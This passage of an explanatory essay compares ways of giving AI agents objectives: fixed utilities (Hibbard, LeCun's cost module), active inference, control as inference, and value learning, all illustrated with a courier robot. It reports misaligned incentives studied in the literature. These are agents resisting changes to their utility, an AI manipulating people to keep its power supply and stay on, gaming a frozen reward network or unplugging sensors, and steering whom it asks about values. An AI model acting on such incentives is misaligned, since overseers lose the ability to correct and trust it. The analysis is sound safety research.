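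Hibbard's agent makes this harder, because the designer writes the score before the agent has learned its model. The designer specifies, for example, "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and adds names, pictures or descriptions that should identify John Smith and his health in whatever model the agent learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching will be available but doesn't describe them. He remarks that a match may change, but otherwise leaves open whether it still holds after the agent learns more.

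Hibbard also proves that his agent wouldn't rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. For example, a courier with w = 10,000 wouldn't lower w to 1,000, because it predicts that it would then take the fast route, which scores −5 by its present standard.

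This stability is a problem for the view as a whole. By the same calculation, it would be a loss if the city council lowered w. If the robot's world model covers the council and the robot can act to stop the change, it has a reason to do so. Hibbard notes that his result agrees with Steve Omohundro's argument that AI agents will try to protect their utility functions from modification. Being able to edit a number in a file is therefore not enough when the system that uses the number can anticipate the edit.

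### LeCun's cost module

The best-known current version of the view comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He has since left to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models, according to *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (Observer, 2026).

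Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. One is a short-term memory that keeps track of states and their costs. The table covers the other five and splits the cost module into its two halves.

| Part | What it does | Hand-written or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Learned |
| World model | Predicts the states that proposed actions would lead to | Learned |
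| Intrinsic cost | Computes the immediate "discomfort" of a state | Hand-written and immutable |
| Critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Learned |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | A search procedure, which can also train a faster policy |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand | Learned, by a method still to be worked out |

To plan a trip, the courier's actor would propose a sequence of movements. The world model would predict the resulting states, and the cost module would turn them into a number. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to the plan would change that number. The actor would adjust the plan to lower the number and repeat this until it found no further improvement. The robot would then carry out the first movement and could plan again from wherever it ended up.

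Like Hibbard's utility, the intrinsic cost takes estimated or predicted states of the world as its input. The critic is a value function, so it can fail to predict a penalty that never occurred in its training data, even though the intrinsic cost includes that penalty.

Two other learned parts, the configurator and the world model, affect what the fixed cost achieves. The configurator can modulate the cost module for different tasks. Because the configurator is trained, training could lead it to turn a fixed cost up or down, which weakens the guarantee of immutability unless someone also limits the configurator. LeCun wants the world model to predict abstract summaries rather than every pixel, and he lets the encoder that produces these summaries drop details that are hard to predict. This is sensible for leaves on a tree, but if a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is also hard to predict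 and the summary omits them, no intrinsic cost can take them into account.

In the slides for his lecture *World Models* at Brown University on 1 April 2026 (not the survey of the same name), LeCun now describes the score in terms of a "task objective" and "guardrail objectives" instead of discomfort. The task objective scores how well the plan accomplishes the job, and the guardrails apply safety constraints to the states along the way. In his example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level of the planner reduces the distance to Paris, which gives the level below it the subgoal of reducing the distance to the airport.

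In the slides, LeCun also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning. He would keep it only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted, and he doesn't list the objectives as something it would correct. In remarks that Crest Africa reported, he described the aim as hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only towards "objectives we give them, subject to guardrails", and gave "submission to humans", "empathy" and "don't run people over" as examples of guardrails.

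In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Google's James Manyika asks where the objective comes from in science, where researchers often explore without a set goal. LeCun answers that it can come from curiosity, with a system estimating how reliable its predictions are, trying the actions whose results it is unsure of, and correcting its model. People could write that objective by hand because it refers only to the model's uncertainty. But it specifies only which experiments would be informative, not which discoveries would be good to have.

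### The case for a fixed score

The design's most attractive feature is that people can read the standard the agent uses. With w = 10,000, the courier's fast route has a total penalty of 25, made up of 15 for the minutes it takes and 10 for the risk of injury, while the slow route has a penalty of 20. An inspector can see that the robot chose the slow route because of the risk of injury. If the robot does hit someone, she can also find out whether the forecast risk was too low or the penalty for injury was too small, which are faults that need different repairs.

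The scoring function also stays the same while the robot learns. A year of traffic data should change its forecast of injuries but not how much an injury matters. If the council wants to change how much it matters, an engineer edits one number and the next plan reflects it. LeCun contrasts this with language models, whose developers adjust behaviour by further training. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", "not by fine-tuning".

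These advantages apply only to scores with readable terms, and the working demonstrations in the Brown slides use a different kind. In one of them, a robot plans with a world model by reducing the distance between the state it predicts and a target state. People chose to use a distance, but the robot measures it in a space that a neural network learned, where one unit has no obvious meaning in minutes or injuries. The faster policy in the table also weakens the explanation. LeCun (2022) showed in an April talk how the system could train this policy on finished plans so that it can act without searching, but an action chosen this way has no list of predicted costs to inspect.

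### Costs that nobody can write down

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) goes through the terms that LeCun suggested for the intrinsic cost and asks what code would implement them. His central criticism is that a designer can write a cost for a low battery in one line of code, because a battery has a gauge, but there is no comparable way to measure kindness.

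Some of the terms are easy to write but dangerous, such as hunger (a low energy supply), pain and curiosity, which LeCun's paper mentions. If a capable AI avoids running out of power and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own supply, if necessary by manipulating them. Byrnes argues that deleting those three terms wouldn't be enough. An AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

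Other terms are supposed to counteract this, such as a low cost for "perceiving joy in nearby humans" and a high one for perceiving their pain. The paper gives no procedure for computing them, so Byrnes guesses at one. Engineers would record video from the robot and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. They would combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it, and train a network to predict that score for any frame. Then they would freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

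The fixed function is a learned model rather than one written by hand, and freezing it preserves any mistakes it contains. Scoring honesty would probably also require a frozen learned model, since whether a statement deceives someone depends on what that person comes to believe.

One of Byrnes's examples is an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin drips while they deliriously thank it. This outcome might score 10 out of 10 for joy, praise, company and interaction, and 0 for pain. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect a different outcome, though he doesn't claim that this one would follow.

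The example involves two separate problems of generalisation. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any the raters saw, and the critic has to predict the scores of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes both problems worse, because the actor searches for the plan with the best score, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the network overrates it. The more plans the actor compares, the more accurate the scores need to be. Suppose the network greatly overrates 1 plan in 10,000. An actor that compares 10 random plans will come across an overrated one in about 1 decision in 1,000. If it compares 100,000, it will almost certainly find at least one, and that plan may well get the top score.

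Byrnes also imagines an AI that likes watching films of happy people because they trigger the frozen network, and that learns to edit the films until certain textures produce absurdly high scores. This is self-deception, which this kind of agent was supposed to avoid. Hibbard says that watching a film updates his model of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real world, so a film doesn't satisfy his wish for his dogs to be happy. An agent gets this protection only if its score depends on the part of its model that represents real people, and the network in Byrnes's guess takes video frames as input instead.

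### What the design's defenders reply

A commenter on Byrnes's post made almost exactly this point in LeCun's defence. In the actual proposal, the cost module reads the world model's latent variables, so a good model could distinguish a happy neighbour from a film of one. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the first problem but saw no reason to think it would eliminate the problem. Using latent variables also makes the ratings harder to collect. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the right score depends on which of these the AI's internal state represents, and raters can't easily tell. The latent variables also keep changing as the world model learns, while the cost module that reads them is supposed to stay frozen.

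Another commenter thought "immutable" should mean "revised slowly and with care". People would update the cost function between versions of the system, and the upper levels of the world model would change slowly enough for people to keep understanding them. The commenter suggested that those levels might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. That would help with the changing variables, but it would defeat much of the purpose of learning a world model.

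A third suggestion was to train a network on video and text and have it rate how a typical person would feel in a situation. The rating is an attributed judgement, which the agent would then use as its own verdict. Such ratings may well be more accurate than ratings of a few hours of robot footage. Byrnes replied that he had assumed engineers would use pretrained networks anyway, and that the hard part was something else.

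LeCun answers that safety is a matter of engineering. He has compared AI to turbojets and cars, which nobody made safe by solving a single problem in advance. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that recent security incidents involving AI agents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks.

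The comparison with turbojets is persuasive for guardrails like "don't run people over", because engineers can state the constraint in terms of speed and distance, stage thousands of near misses, and fix what goes wrong, though they may still choose bad numbers. The comparison is weaker for empathy, because a planner that minimises a learned cost does something close to searching for the conditions that its tests left out, which a turbine blade doesn't do. Byrnes adds that being able to reproduce a failure wouldn't be enough to fix the problem, because researchers don't know how to make networks reliable on inputs chosen to exploit their errors.

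The disagreement is partly about how inventive the agent will be. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing plans that differ too much from anything in the training data, but he thinks the obvious versions of this penalty would severely limit an AI's ability to learn and do research. The penalty would have little effect on an AI courier that stays on mapped streets, but a system meant to design better solar cells would lose most of its usefulness, because it has to find designs that nobody has tried.

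## The view that preferences should be written as predictions

In active inference, the agent plans entirely with probability distributions and acts so that its observations will match one of them, the prior preference. It has no counterpart to LeCun's cost module.

The theory starts from the fact that animals have to keep quantities such as blood sugar and temperature within narrow limits. Levine describes a creature whose prior preference puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. A cold reading is improbable under that distribution, and therefore surprising, so the creature puts on a coat. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) notes that "surprise" is used idiosyncratically here to mean both unexpected and undesirable. A hiker in a snowstorm may be quite sure she will get cold, but the cold still counts as surprising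 because her prior preference gives it a low probability.

Much of the theory's appeal is that it treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it observes. In perception, the agent revises its beliefs to fit the world. Because its preferences are also written as predictions, it can reduce the mismatch by acting to bring about what it prefers.

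### From utilities to preferred probabilities

Written out in full, the translation from utilities to prior preferences is

ln g(o) = β × U(o) + c

Here g(o) is the preferred probability of outcome o, U(o) is its utility, β is a positive scale factor, and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses this conversion with β = 1. The general form, with β, is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) derives it from a trade-off between uncertainty and a quantity of interest.

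The constant disappears when we compare two outcomes. For the courier robot on the fast route, this leaves

g(no injury) / g(injury) = e^(β × w)

With β = 0.001, an injury cost of 5,000 makes "no injury" e^5, or about 148, times as "expected" as "injury". Doubling the cost to 10,000 raises that ratio to e^10, or about 22,000.

| | w = 1,000 | w = 5,000 | w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of injury on the fast route | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
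| Preferred ratio of "no injury" to "injury" | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Preferred probability of injury | 16% | 0.34% | 0.002% |

The robot with w = 5,000 has two probabilities for the same event. The 0.1 per cent is a forecast, which accident records could show to be wrong. Those records could not refute the 0.34 per cent, because it expresses a preference by restating w as a probability. An insurer who mistook the preference for the forecast would overestimate the danger more than threefold. If w were 10,000, the same mistake would lead the insurer to underestimate the danger by a factor of about 44.

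### Expected free energy

The agent scores each available action by its expected free energy and favours the action with the lowest score. In a version that follows Levine, the score for a single step is

G(a) = E[−ln g(o)] − I(s; o)

The first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations. The prior preference determines how surprising each observation is, and the agent's forecast determines how much each one counts in the average. By the conversion above, this term equals −β times the expected utility, minus a constant, so on its own it would leave the courier's choices unchanged.

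The second term is the expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state s from the observation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate it with a maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, with each arm equally likely to hold the cheese. A cue in a third place shows the agent where the cheese is. Entering either arm traps the agent there, and the agent can plan only one step ahead. A one-step planner that cared only about cheese and shocks would have no reason to visit the cue. The active inference agent visits it first, because the cue provides one bit of information, and then goes to the cheese.

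An ordinary utility maximiser would also visit the cue if it could plan two steps ahead. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that needs less computation. The term can also keep an agent learning when there is no reward to gain. When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a simple navigation game, their active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model, while an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, did not. But a Bayesian reinforcement learner explored too, so active inference isn't the only way to get this behaviour.

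The information term causes trouble for the courier. Before a trip on the fast route, the robot doesn't know whether it will injure someone, and afterwards it does. If it can clearly observe what happened, the trip is therefore informative, by about 0.0079 natural units of information. One minute is worth only 0.001 on this scale, so the information counts for as much as 7.9 saved minutes. With w = 10,000, the fast route had an expected utility of −5 and lost to the slow route's 0. The information raises it to 2.9, and the robot takes the fast route. *Its uncertainty about whether it will hurt a pedestrian has become a reason to go.*

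Raising β to 1 almost removes the problem, because the same information is then worth about half a second. But the choice of unit, which made no difference under expected utility, now determines how much learning counts relative to everything else the robot cares about. Sajid and colleagues consider it an advantage that the theory needs no separate parameter for weighing exploration against reward, though they add that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. In the courier's case β plays that role, and someone has to choose its value.

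Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only information about variables the agent has preferences over. That would stop a robot from leaving its task to study pigeons, but it wouldn't help here, because injury is one of those variables.

Levine's version has another weakness, which Hibbard's two-step utility was meant to avoid. The prior preference applies to observations, so the courier can satisfy it by unplugging its bump sensor. The courier loses the sensor's information, but at w = 10,000 and β = 0.001, the fast route still scores higher with the sensor unplugged (the equivalent of 5 minutes) than with it working (2.9). Designers can avoid this by defining the preference over states of the world instead, but they then face Hibbard's problem of identifying the right states in a learned model.

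### Control as inference

Control as inference, a framework from reinforcement learning, also turns planning into a problem about probabilities, but it gives value a variable of its own. In Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, this comparison is the main subject. The framework adds a yes-or-no variable to the model that records whether a step was "optimal", and sets

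P(optimal | state, action) = e^r

where r is the reward, which must be zero or negative for the result to be a probability. The agent then works out which actions are likely on the assumption that it will turn out to have acted optimally. The rest of the model still describes how the world behaves, with no bias towards good outcomes.

This assumption can make a robot plan as if accidents hardly ever happen. Suppose the courier robot loses 0.001 for each minute on the road and 10 for an injury, which is the w = 10,000 case at the scale used above. Its probability of "optimal" is 0.980 for the slow route, 0.985 for the fast route without an injury, and almost 0 with one. Averaging over the risk of injury gives the fast route 0.984, so the robot chooses it. It would do so for *any* w, because an injury can't push the probability below zero. Once the robot assumes that it will have acted optimally,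 its probability of injury on the fast route also falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22 million.

Millidge and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which requires the agent's beliefs about how the world responds to equal its model's forecast. Without this requirement, the agent tends to seek risk, because it assumes it can alter the world's behaviour to avoid bad outcomes. The requirement makes the courier score the routes by expected reward and take the slow one.

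Agents also explore differently under the two frameworks. Control as inference favours varied actions, so the agent explores randomly, whereas active inference leads the agent to where it expects to learn something. According to Millidge and colleagues, the drawback is that active inference gives up an unbiased world model for one that "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled".

That description fits some versions better than others. Murray-Smith and colleagues treat the preference prior, the model of how the world changes and the model of what the sensors will show as separate parts. An engineer who keeps them separate can still give the insurer an honest forecast. The bias appears when someone combines the preference with the other two into a single distribution and treats the result as a description of the world.

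### Choosing the preferences

Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the difficulty of writing a good reward function by using prior beliefs about preferred outcomes instead. But someone still has to specify those beliefs. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how to do this, and tested four ways of doing it.

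Their agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from the top left corner to the bottom right, without knowing what each move would do. A "hard" preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a "soft" one spread it out, giving more to squares closer to the goal. The researchers also gave some agents a single preference for the whole trip and others a different one for each step, which they call goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes. Each agent compared 256 four-move plans, six of which reached the goal.

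| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | Every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures until the end |
| Soft, without shaping | Slower still, with a sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes |
| Hard, without shaping | Much the same, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer arrivals overall |

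The agents with shaped preferences did best but learned less about the grid, because they settled on one path. The agents without shaping eventually found all six paths, so they might cope better if one path were blocked.

Torresan and colleagues also found that agents without shaping sometimes rated plans that missed the goal above plans that reached it. The reason is in the mathematics. The agents can always see which square they are on, and in that case the two terms of the expected free energy combine into a single quantity, the risk:

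risk = Σ Q(o) × ln(Q(o) / g(o))

Q(o) is the predicted probability of landing on square o. The agents' full score also rewards learning what the moves do. Suppose the prior preference puts 92 per cent on the goal and 1 per cent on each of the other eight squares. A familiar, correct plan spends three moves on squares other than the goal, at a risk of 4.6 each, and reaches the goal on the fourth, for a total of 13.9. If the agent doesn't know where another plan leads and gives every square the same probability at each move, the risk is only 1.9 per move, or 7.6 in total. The unfamiliar plan has the lower risk because a flat forecast is closer to the preference than a confident forecast of a square other than the goal. With shaping, the preference at each step matches the square the correct plan reaches, so that plan's total risk falls to about 0.3.

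Most of the agents without shaping still reached the goal because they chose moves using all their plans rather than only the top-rated one. They added up the probabilities of the plans that recommended each move and took the move with the highest total.

Experiments on a nine-square grid provide little evidence about robots in traffic, but they do support Torresan and colleagues' conclusion that specifying a prior preference is effectively designing a reward function. Hard preferences correspond to rare rewards, soft preferences to frequent ones, and goal shaping to an old technique of rewarding intermediate steps.

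Sajid and colleagues suggest instead letting the agent learn its preferences from the outcomes it achieves. They acknowledge that the agent may then settle into habits that would count as minimising reward in reinforcement learning. If the courier learned this way on the fast route, it would see 999 safe trips for every injury. A preferred ratio of 999 to 1 corresponds to w = 6,900 at our scale. On a road where it injured someone every tenth trip, the ratio would be 9 to 1 and w would be only 2,200. The courier would therefore give each injury less weight the more people it hurt. This may be a reasonable model of how an animal adapts to its surroundings, but it would make the courier judge what should happen by what has already happened.

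### Does the theory leave room for desire?

A common view in philosophy is that people act because of their beliefs and desires. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire moves a person to change the world to fit it. If the mind contains only predictions, it is hard to see where desires belong. Philosophers have called this prediction-only view of the mind a "desert landscape".

The philosopher Colin Klein, and the psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press, argue that a purely predictive account leaves motivation unexplained. Andy Clark, and separately Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer, defend the theory and argue that it can accommodate desire. (David Lewis's theorem on desire and belief concerns a different reduction, of desires to beliefs about what is good.)

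An agent that only wanted its predictions to come true should look for the most predictable place, such as a dark, quiet room, and stay there. People don't do this. Levine gives the usual answers to this puzzle, that the agent compares its observations with a separate goal distribution and that it also values information. A hungry animal leaves the dark room because its goal distribution gives hunger a low probability, even if it confidently predicts more hunger.

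This solves the puzzle, but does so by adding a distribution that specifies what the agent wants. Wilson and colleagues accept this. They identify beliefs with the agent's updated estimates of the state of the world and desires with its prior preferences over observations, and they argue that active inference preserves the classical distinction between the two. Their agent can believe it is in one state while wanting an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

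We can tell whether the courier robot's prior preference is a belief or a desire by comparing how its forecast and its preference respond to evidence. Suppose new records show that the fast route injures someone on 1 trip in 200. A robot that works properly raises its forecast of injury on that route to 0.5 per cent, leaves its prior preference alone and becomes more inclined to take the slow route. The forecast behaves like a belief and the preference like a desire, even though both are probabilities. The critics have a stronger case against agents that learn their preferences from experience. If the same records also change what the robot prefers, its "desire" is responding to evidence as a belief would.

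### Gottwald and Braun's objections

Gottwald and Braun argue that the most popular version of active inference lacks one of the theory's attractions, which is that perception and action minimise the same quantity. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an agent adjusts its beliefs to fit a fixed target. In this version, the target includes the expected free energy, which depends on the agent's beliefs, so the target changes as the agent adjusts them. In practice, researchers ignore this dependence and let perception and action minimise two different quantities. Gottwald and Braun found that accounting for the dependence instead of ignoring it can produce very different behaviour, even in simple grid worlds.

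They also object that no first principle determines how to combine preferences with forecasts. Some researchers put the preferences into a score for actions, as above. Others multiply them directly into the predictive model, an approach that Gottwald and Braun show is a special case of control as inference. The popular version also relied on an approximation that treats successive states as independent, which they consider too crude for many tasks where the next state depends on the present one.

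The most important question for a designer is whether the agent should match the preferred distribution or simply make preferred outcomes likely. An agent that maximizes expected utility makes preferred outcomes likely, while the popular version of active inference aims for a match, provided that observations reflect the state of the world precisely. Suppose the robot courier with w = 5,000 and β = 0.001 has to choose between two equally fast roads, one with an injury risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a risk of about 1 in 150. Its preferred ratio of safe fast trips to injuries is 148 to 1, which the dangerous road matches almost exactly. The robot therefore chooses the dangerous road, because it treats a number meant to express how bad an injury is as a target for how often injuries should happen.

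Supporters have partial answers. Sajid and colleagues argue that matching really does differ from reward maximisation, since an agent should divide its time among outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. That makes sense for an animal that needs some food, some water and some sleep, but not for injuries, where the right proportion is as close to zero as possible.

Torresan and colleagues cite a later proof by Lancelot Da Costa and others that minimising expected free energy can also maximise reward when an agent plans recursively over a finite number of steps. The example of the two roads shows that this can't hold at every scale. If β is 1 instead of 0.001, the preferred ratio becomes e^5,000 to 1 and the robot picks the safer road. A designer can therefore avoid the quota by making the preferences sharp enough, but only if she knows this is necessary.

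Gottwald and Braun accept that goals can be written as probabilities or in other terms. They think the important difference is how a theory combines goals with predictions.

### What an auditor can read

Wilson and colleagues argue that active inference is unusually easy to explain because an observer can inspect an agent's beliefs, preferences, predictions and plans separately. This is largely right for a small model with labelled tables. An auditor with the courier's full prior preference can even recover w without knowing β. At w = 5,000, the log of the probability ratio between "no injury" and "injury" is 5, and the same figure for an early arrival and a slow one is 0.005. The second value represents 5 minutes and the first is 1,000 times as large, so one injury counts as much as 5,000 minutes.

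She needs precise figures, though. Rounded to whole percentages, the early and slow arrivals both have a preferred probability of 50 per cent, so she can't recover the exchange rate. She also needs β to predict what the robot will do. If she knew only that w was 10,000, she would expect the robot to take the slow route, but at β = 0.001 the information term makes it take the fast one.

If the engineers multiply the forecast and the preference together and keep only the product, someone who sees only that product can't separate them. The number for injury might be low because the road is safe or because the robot strongly prefers to avoid injuries. Watching the robot wouldn't show which, because its behaviour is ambiguous in the same way.

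In larger systems, the preferences may be readable but uninformative. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers who scale up active inference commonly borrow environments from reinforcement learning, give the agent the reward as one more observation, and have it prefer high rewards. An auditor who read the prior preference of a courier built this way would learn only that it prefers more reward to less. To find out how much an injury counts, the auditor would have to read the code that computes the reward.

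## The view that values are something the model should learn about

A designer who doesn't know whether the courier's penalty for an injury should be 1,000 minutes or 10,000 could leave the question open. On the value-learning view, the agent treats the right penalty as an unknown, like the condition of a road, and estimates it from evidence.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind. According to the wiki entry *value learning*, he was arguing against plain reinforcement learning, which leads an agent to maximise particular rewards that can diverge from what people value. His agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions, gives each one a probability, and revises the probabilities as it acts and observes. In simplified notation, it rates an action by

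V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations. The outer sum runs over the histories that might follow action a, and the inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions U. As the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent scores each possible future using the probabilities it would assign to the candidates if that future came about.

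### One update for the courier

Suppose the courier robot considers two injury costs, w = 1,000 and w = 10,000, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The expected cost is 5,500, so the fast route scores 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 and the robot takes the slow one.

The robot then sees an experienced human courier, who knows the same risks, take the fast route. This tells it something about w only if it assumes a link between what people do and what they value. Suppose it assumes that human couriers share the residents' values and pick the better route by those values nine times out of ten. By Bayes' rule,

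P(w = 10,000 | fast) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The expected cost falls to 1,900 and the fast route scores 3.1, so the robot takes it. The table shows what happens if the robot makes the same observation but assumes a different link.

| Assumed chance of "fast" if w = 1,000 | Assumed chance of "fast" if w = 10,000 | New probability of w = 10,000 | Expected w | Score of fast route |
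|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 1,900 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 80% | 47% | 5,235 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 5,500 | −0.5 |

The second row might describe couriers who are paid per parcel and hurry whatever they think of injuries. If the robot applied the first row's link to these couriers, it would soon become nearly certain that w is 1,000, even if the true figure were 10,000. Watching more of them wouldn't help, because the robot sees only their routes, not w. The link also includes the judgement that human couriers are the right people to learn from, which no observation could supply.

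The averaging also requires both candidates to value a saved minute at 1 unit. Rescaling an agent's only utility function doesn't affect its choices, but rescaling one of several that it averages can. Suppose a designer rescaled the 10,000 candidate so that an injury counts as −1 and a saved minute as 1/10,000. The candidate would still rank every option in the same order, but its score for the fast route would be −0.0005. The other candidate's score is 4, so at even odds the average is about 2 and the robot takes the fast route.

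### A reason to accept correction

The best argument for value learning is that it gives the agent a reason to listen to people. Hibbard's agent had a reason to stop the city council from changing w because its utility function was fixed, but a robot that is uncertain about w would rather ask people about it.

At even odds, the courier that doesn't ask takes the slow route and scores 0. If it could first get a reliable answer from the council, it would take the fast route half the time, scoring 4, and the slow route half the time, scoring 0, for an average of 2. The answer is therefore worth 2, so the courier would wait up to 2 minutes for it.

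This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. Once it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that w is 10,000, the council's answer is worth half a minute. At 1 in 1,000, the answer is worth about a third of a second, whether the robot's confidence is justified or not. And if w is really 100,000, the robot can't learn this from any answer, because that figure isn't in its pool.

Another problem is that an agent may try to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) establishes the conditions under which some value-learning agents have a motive to do this. For example, suppose the courier's designers define the correct w as the answer given by the first person the robot asks, and the depot manager always says 1,000. Asking the manager guarantees a score of 4, while asking the council gives 2 on average, so the robot asks the manager.

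A robot that treated the manager's answer as evidence wouldn't do this. It would know that he says 1,000 whatever the residents want, so it would learn nothing about their wishes by asking him. The designers created the motive in this example by letting an answer determine the correct value instead of indicating it. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely.

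### Values as hidden causes of reward

People seem to be uncertain about their own values too. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, start from remarks such as "I thought I wanted X", in which a speaker reports a mistaken belief about their own values. They distinguish learning *about* one's values, which means correcting a mental map of them, from the way a reinforcement learner "learns", which may only mean that its behaviour changes.

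They propose that evidence about a person's values comes from reward, the signals by which a brain marks an experience as pleasant or unpleasant, and that her values are a latent variable in her model of those signals. In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, likes the taste and concludes that he values them. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When someone tells him they are healthy, he raises it again without any new reward signal, because he already believes he values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction.

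Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Lorell compares it to finding a wet pavement, which is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinklers are on. Suppose, for illustration, that the diner initially gives a 50 per cent probability to valuing escamoles. He expects to feel disgust 80 per cent of the time at food he doesn't value and 10 per cent of the time at food he does. After feeling disgust, he lowers the probability that he values escamoles to 11 per cent. But if he knows that an inborn aversion to insects independently causes disgust 90 per cent of the time, disgust becomes 98 per cent likely if he doesn't value them and 91 per cent likely if he does. The probability that he values them then falls only to 48 per cent.

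Wentworth makes the same point about heroin. The drug produces a large reward whether or not a person values taking it, so the reward is poor evidence about her values. But in standard reinforcement learning, an accurate value function would count heroin's reward in full.

The title claims that reward bridges the is-ought gap. Reward can let someone infer what she values from facts about her feelings, but only if she already has a view about which feelings are misleading. The diner had to treat his disgust as a reflex before he could discount it. Someone who saw disgust as a sign of her deepest values would draw the opposite conclusion from the same meal.

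Lorell himself asked what the "real values" are if reward is only evidence of them. The follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, answers that they aren't physical things. People can learn about their values only through reward, just as they can learn about Harry Potter only through books and films. This view is coherent, but it makes it hard to say what would count as a mistake. If two people have the same rewards and disagree about which ones to discount, nothing outside their models determines who is right. A courier trying to learn w from both of them would have to side with one of them.

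### What connects the variable to action?

Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's cost module, objected to this account in an exchange of comments with Wentworth. He argued that every agent has some part connected to action, meaning that the agent does things exactly when that part scores them highly. If this part is a latent variable in the world model, something has to mark it as the one to act on. Byrnes asked how that variable would get the mark instead of another, and what would happen if the world model had no suitable variable.

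In his own view, the value function is outside the world model, in a different part of the brain. An adult's world model may include a representation of her value function, but that representation is distinct from the function itself, just as her mental image of her arm is distinct from her arm. A fish can act even though its world model probably has no such representation.

Wentworth conceded part of the objection. People sometimes act against their values and know it at the time. For example, someone may lie in bed fully believing that she ought to get up. Her estimate of her values therefore can't be what directly controls her behaviour. Wentworth had assumed that it was, and he tentatively gave up that assumption.

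He said he still had many questions about the mark. His best guess was that the part of the brain that models values has a lot of inborn structure and assigns values to things in the rest of the world model. The pointers problem is the separate question of whether those values stay attached to the right things as the world model changes.

Byrnes has the stronger argument, because the courier's estimate of the residents' w is only a judgement it attributes to them until Dewey's formula uses that estimate to score routes. An engineer who creates the variable w can connect it to the route scoring herself, so her problem is easier than the brain's. Her problem is harder if the robot has learned its world model from text and video, because she then has to find the right variable among millions of unlabelled ones.

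### Lewis's proof

Once an agent has beliefs about what is good, it is tempting to let those beliefs serve as its desires. The philosopher David Lewis examined this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988) and proved that a simple version of it conflicts with ordinary updating. He gave a shorter proof in *Desire as belief II* (1996). The thesis he attacked is

V(A) = P(Å)

Lewis presented the thesis that V(A) = P(Å) as a challenge to Hume, who held that no belief rationally requires a desire. V(A) is how strongly a rational agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Å, pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that A is good, and P(Å) is the probability the agent assigns to it.

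Let A be "the city opens the shortcut to robots". The 1996 proof, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reconstruct it, goes like this:

1. The agent's desire for A equals its credence that A is good, so V(A) = P(Å).
2. The equation must still hold after the agent learns something. If it learns that A is true, its desire for A becomes P(Å | A).
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
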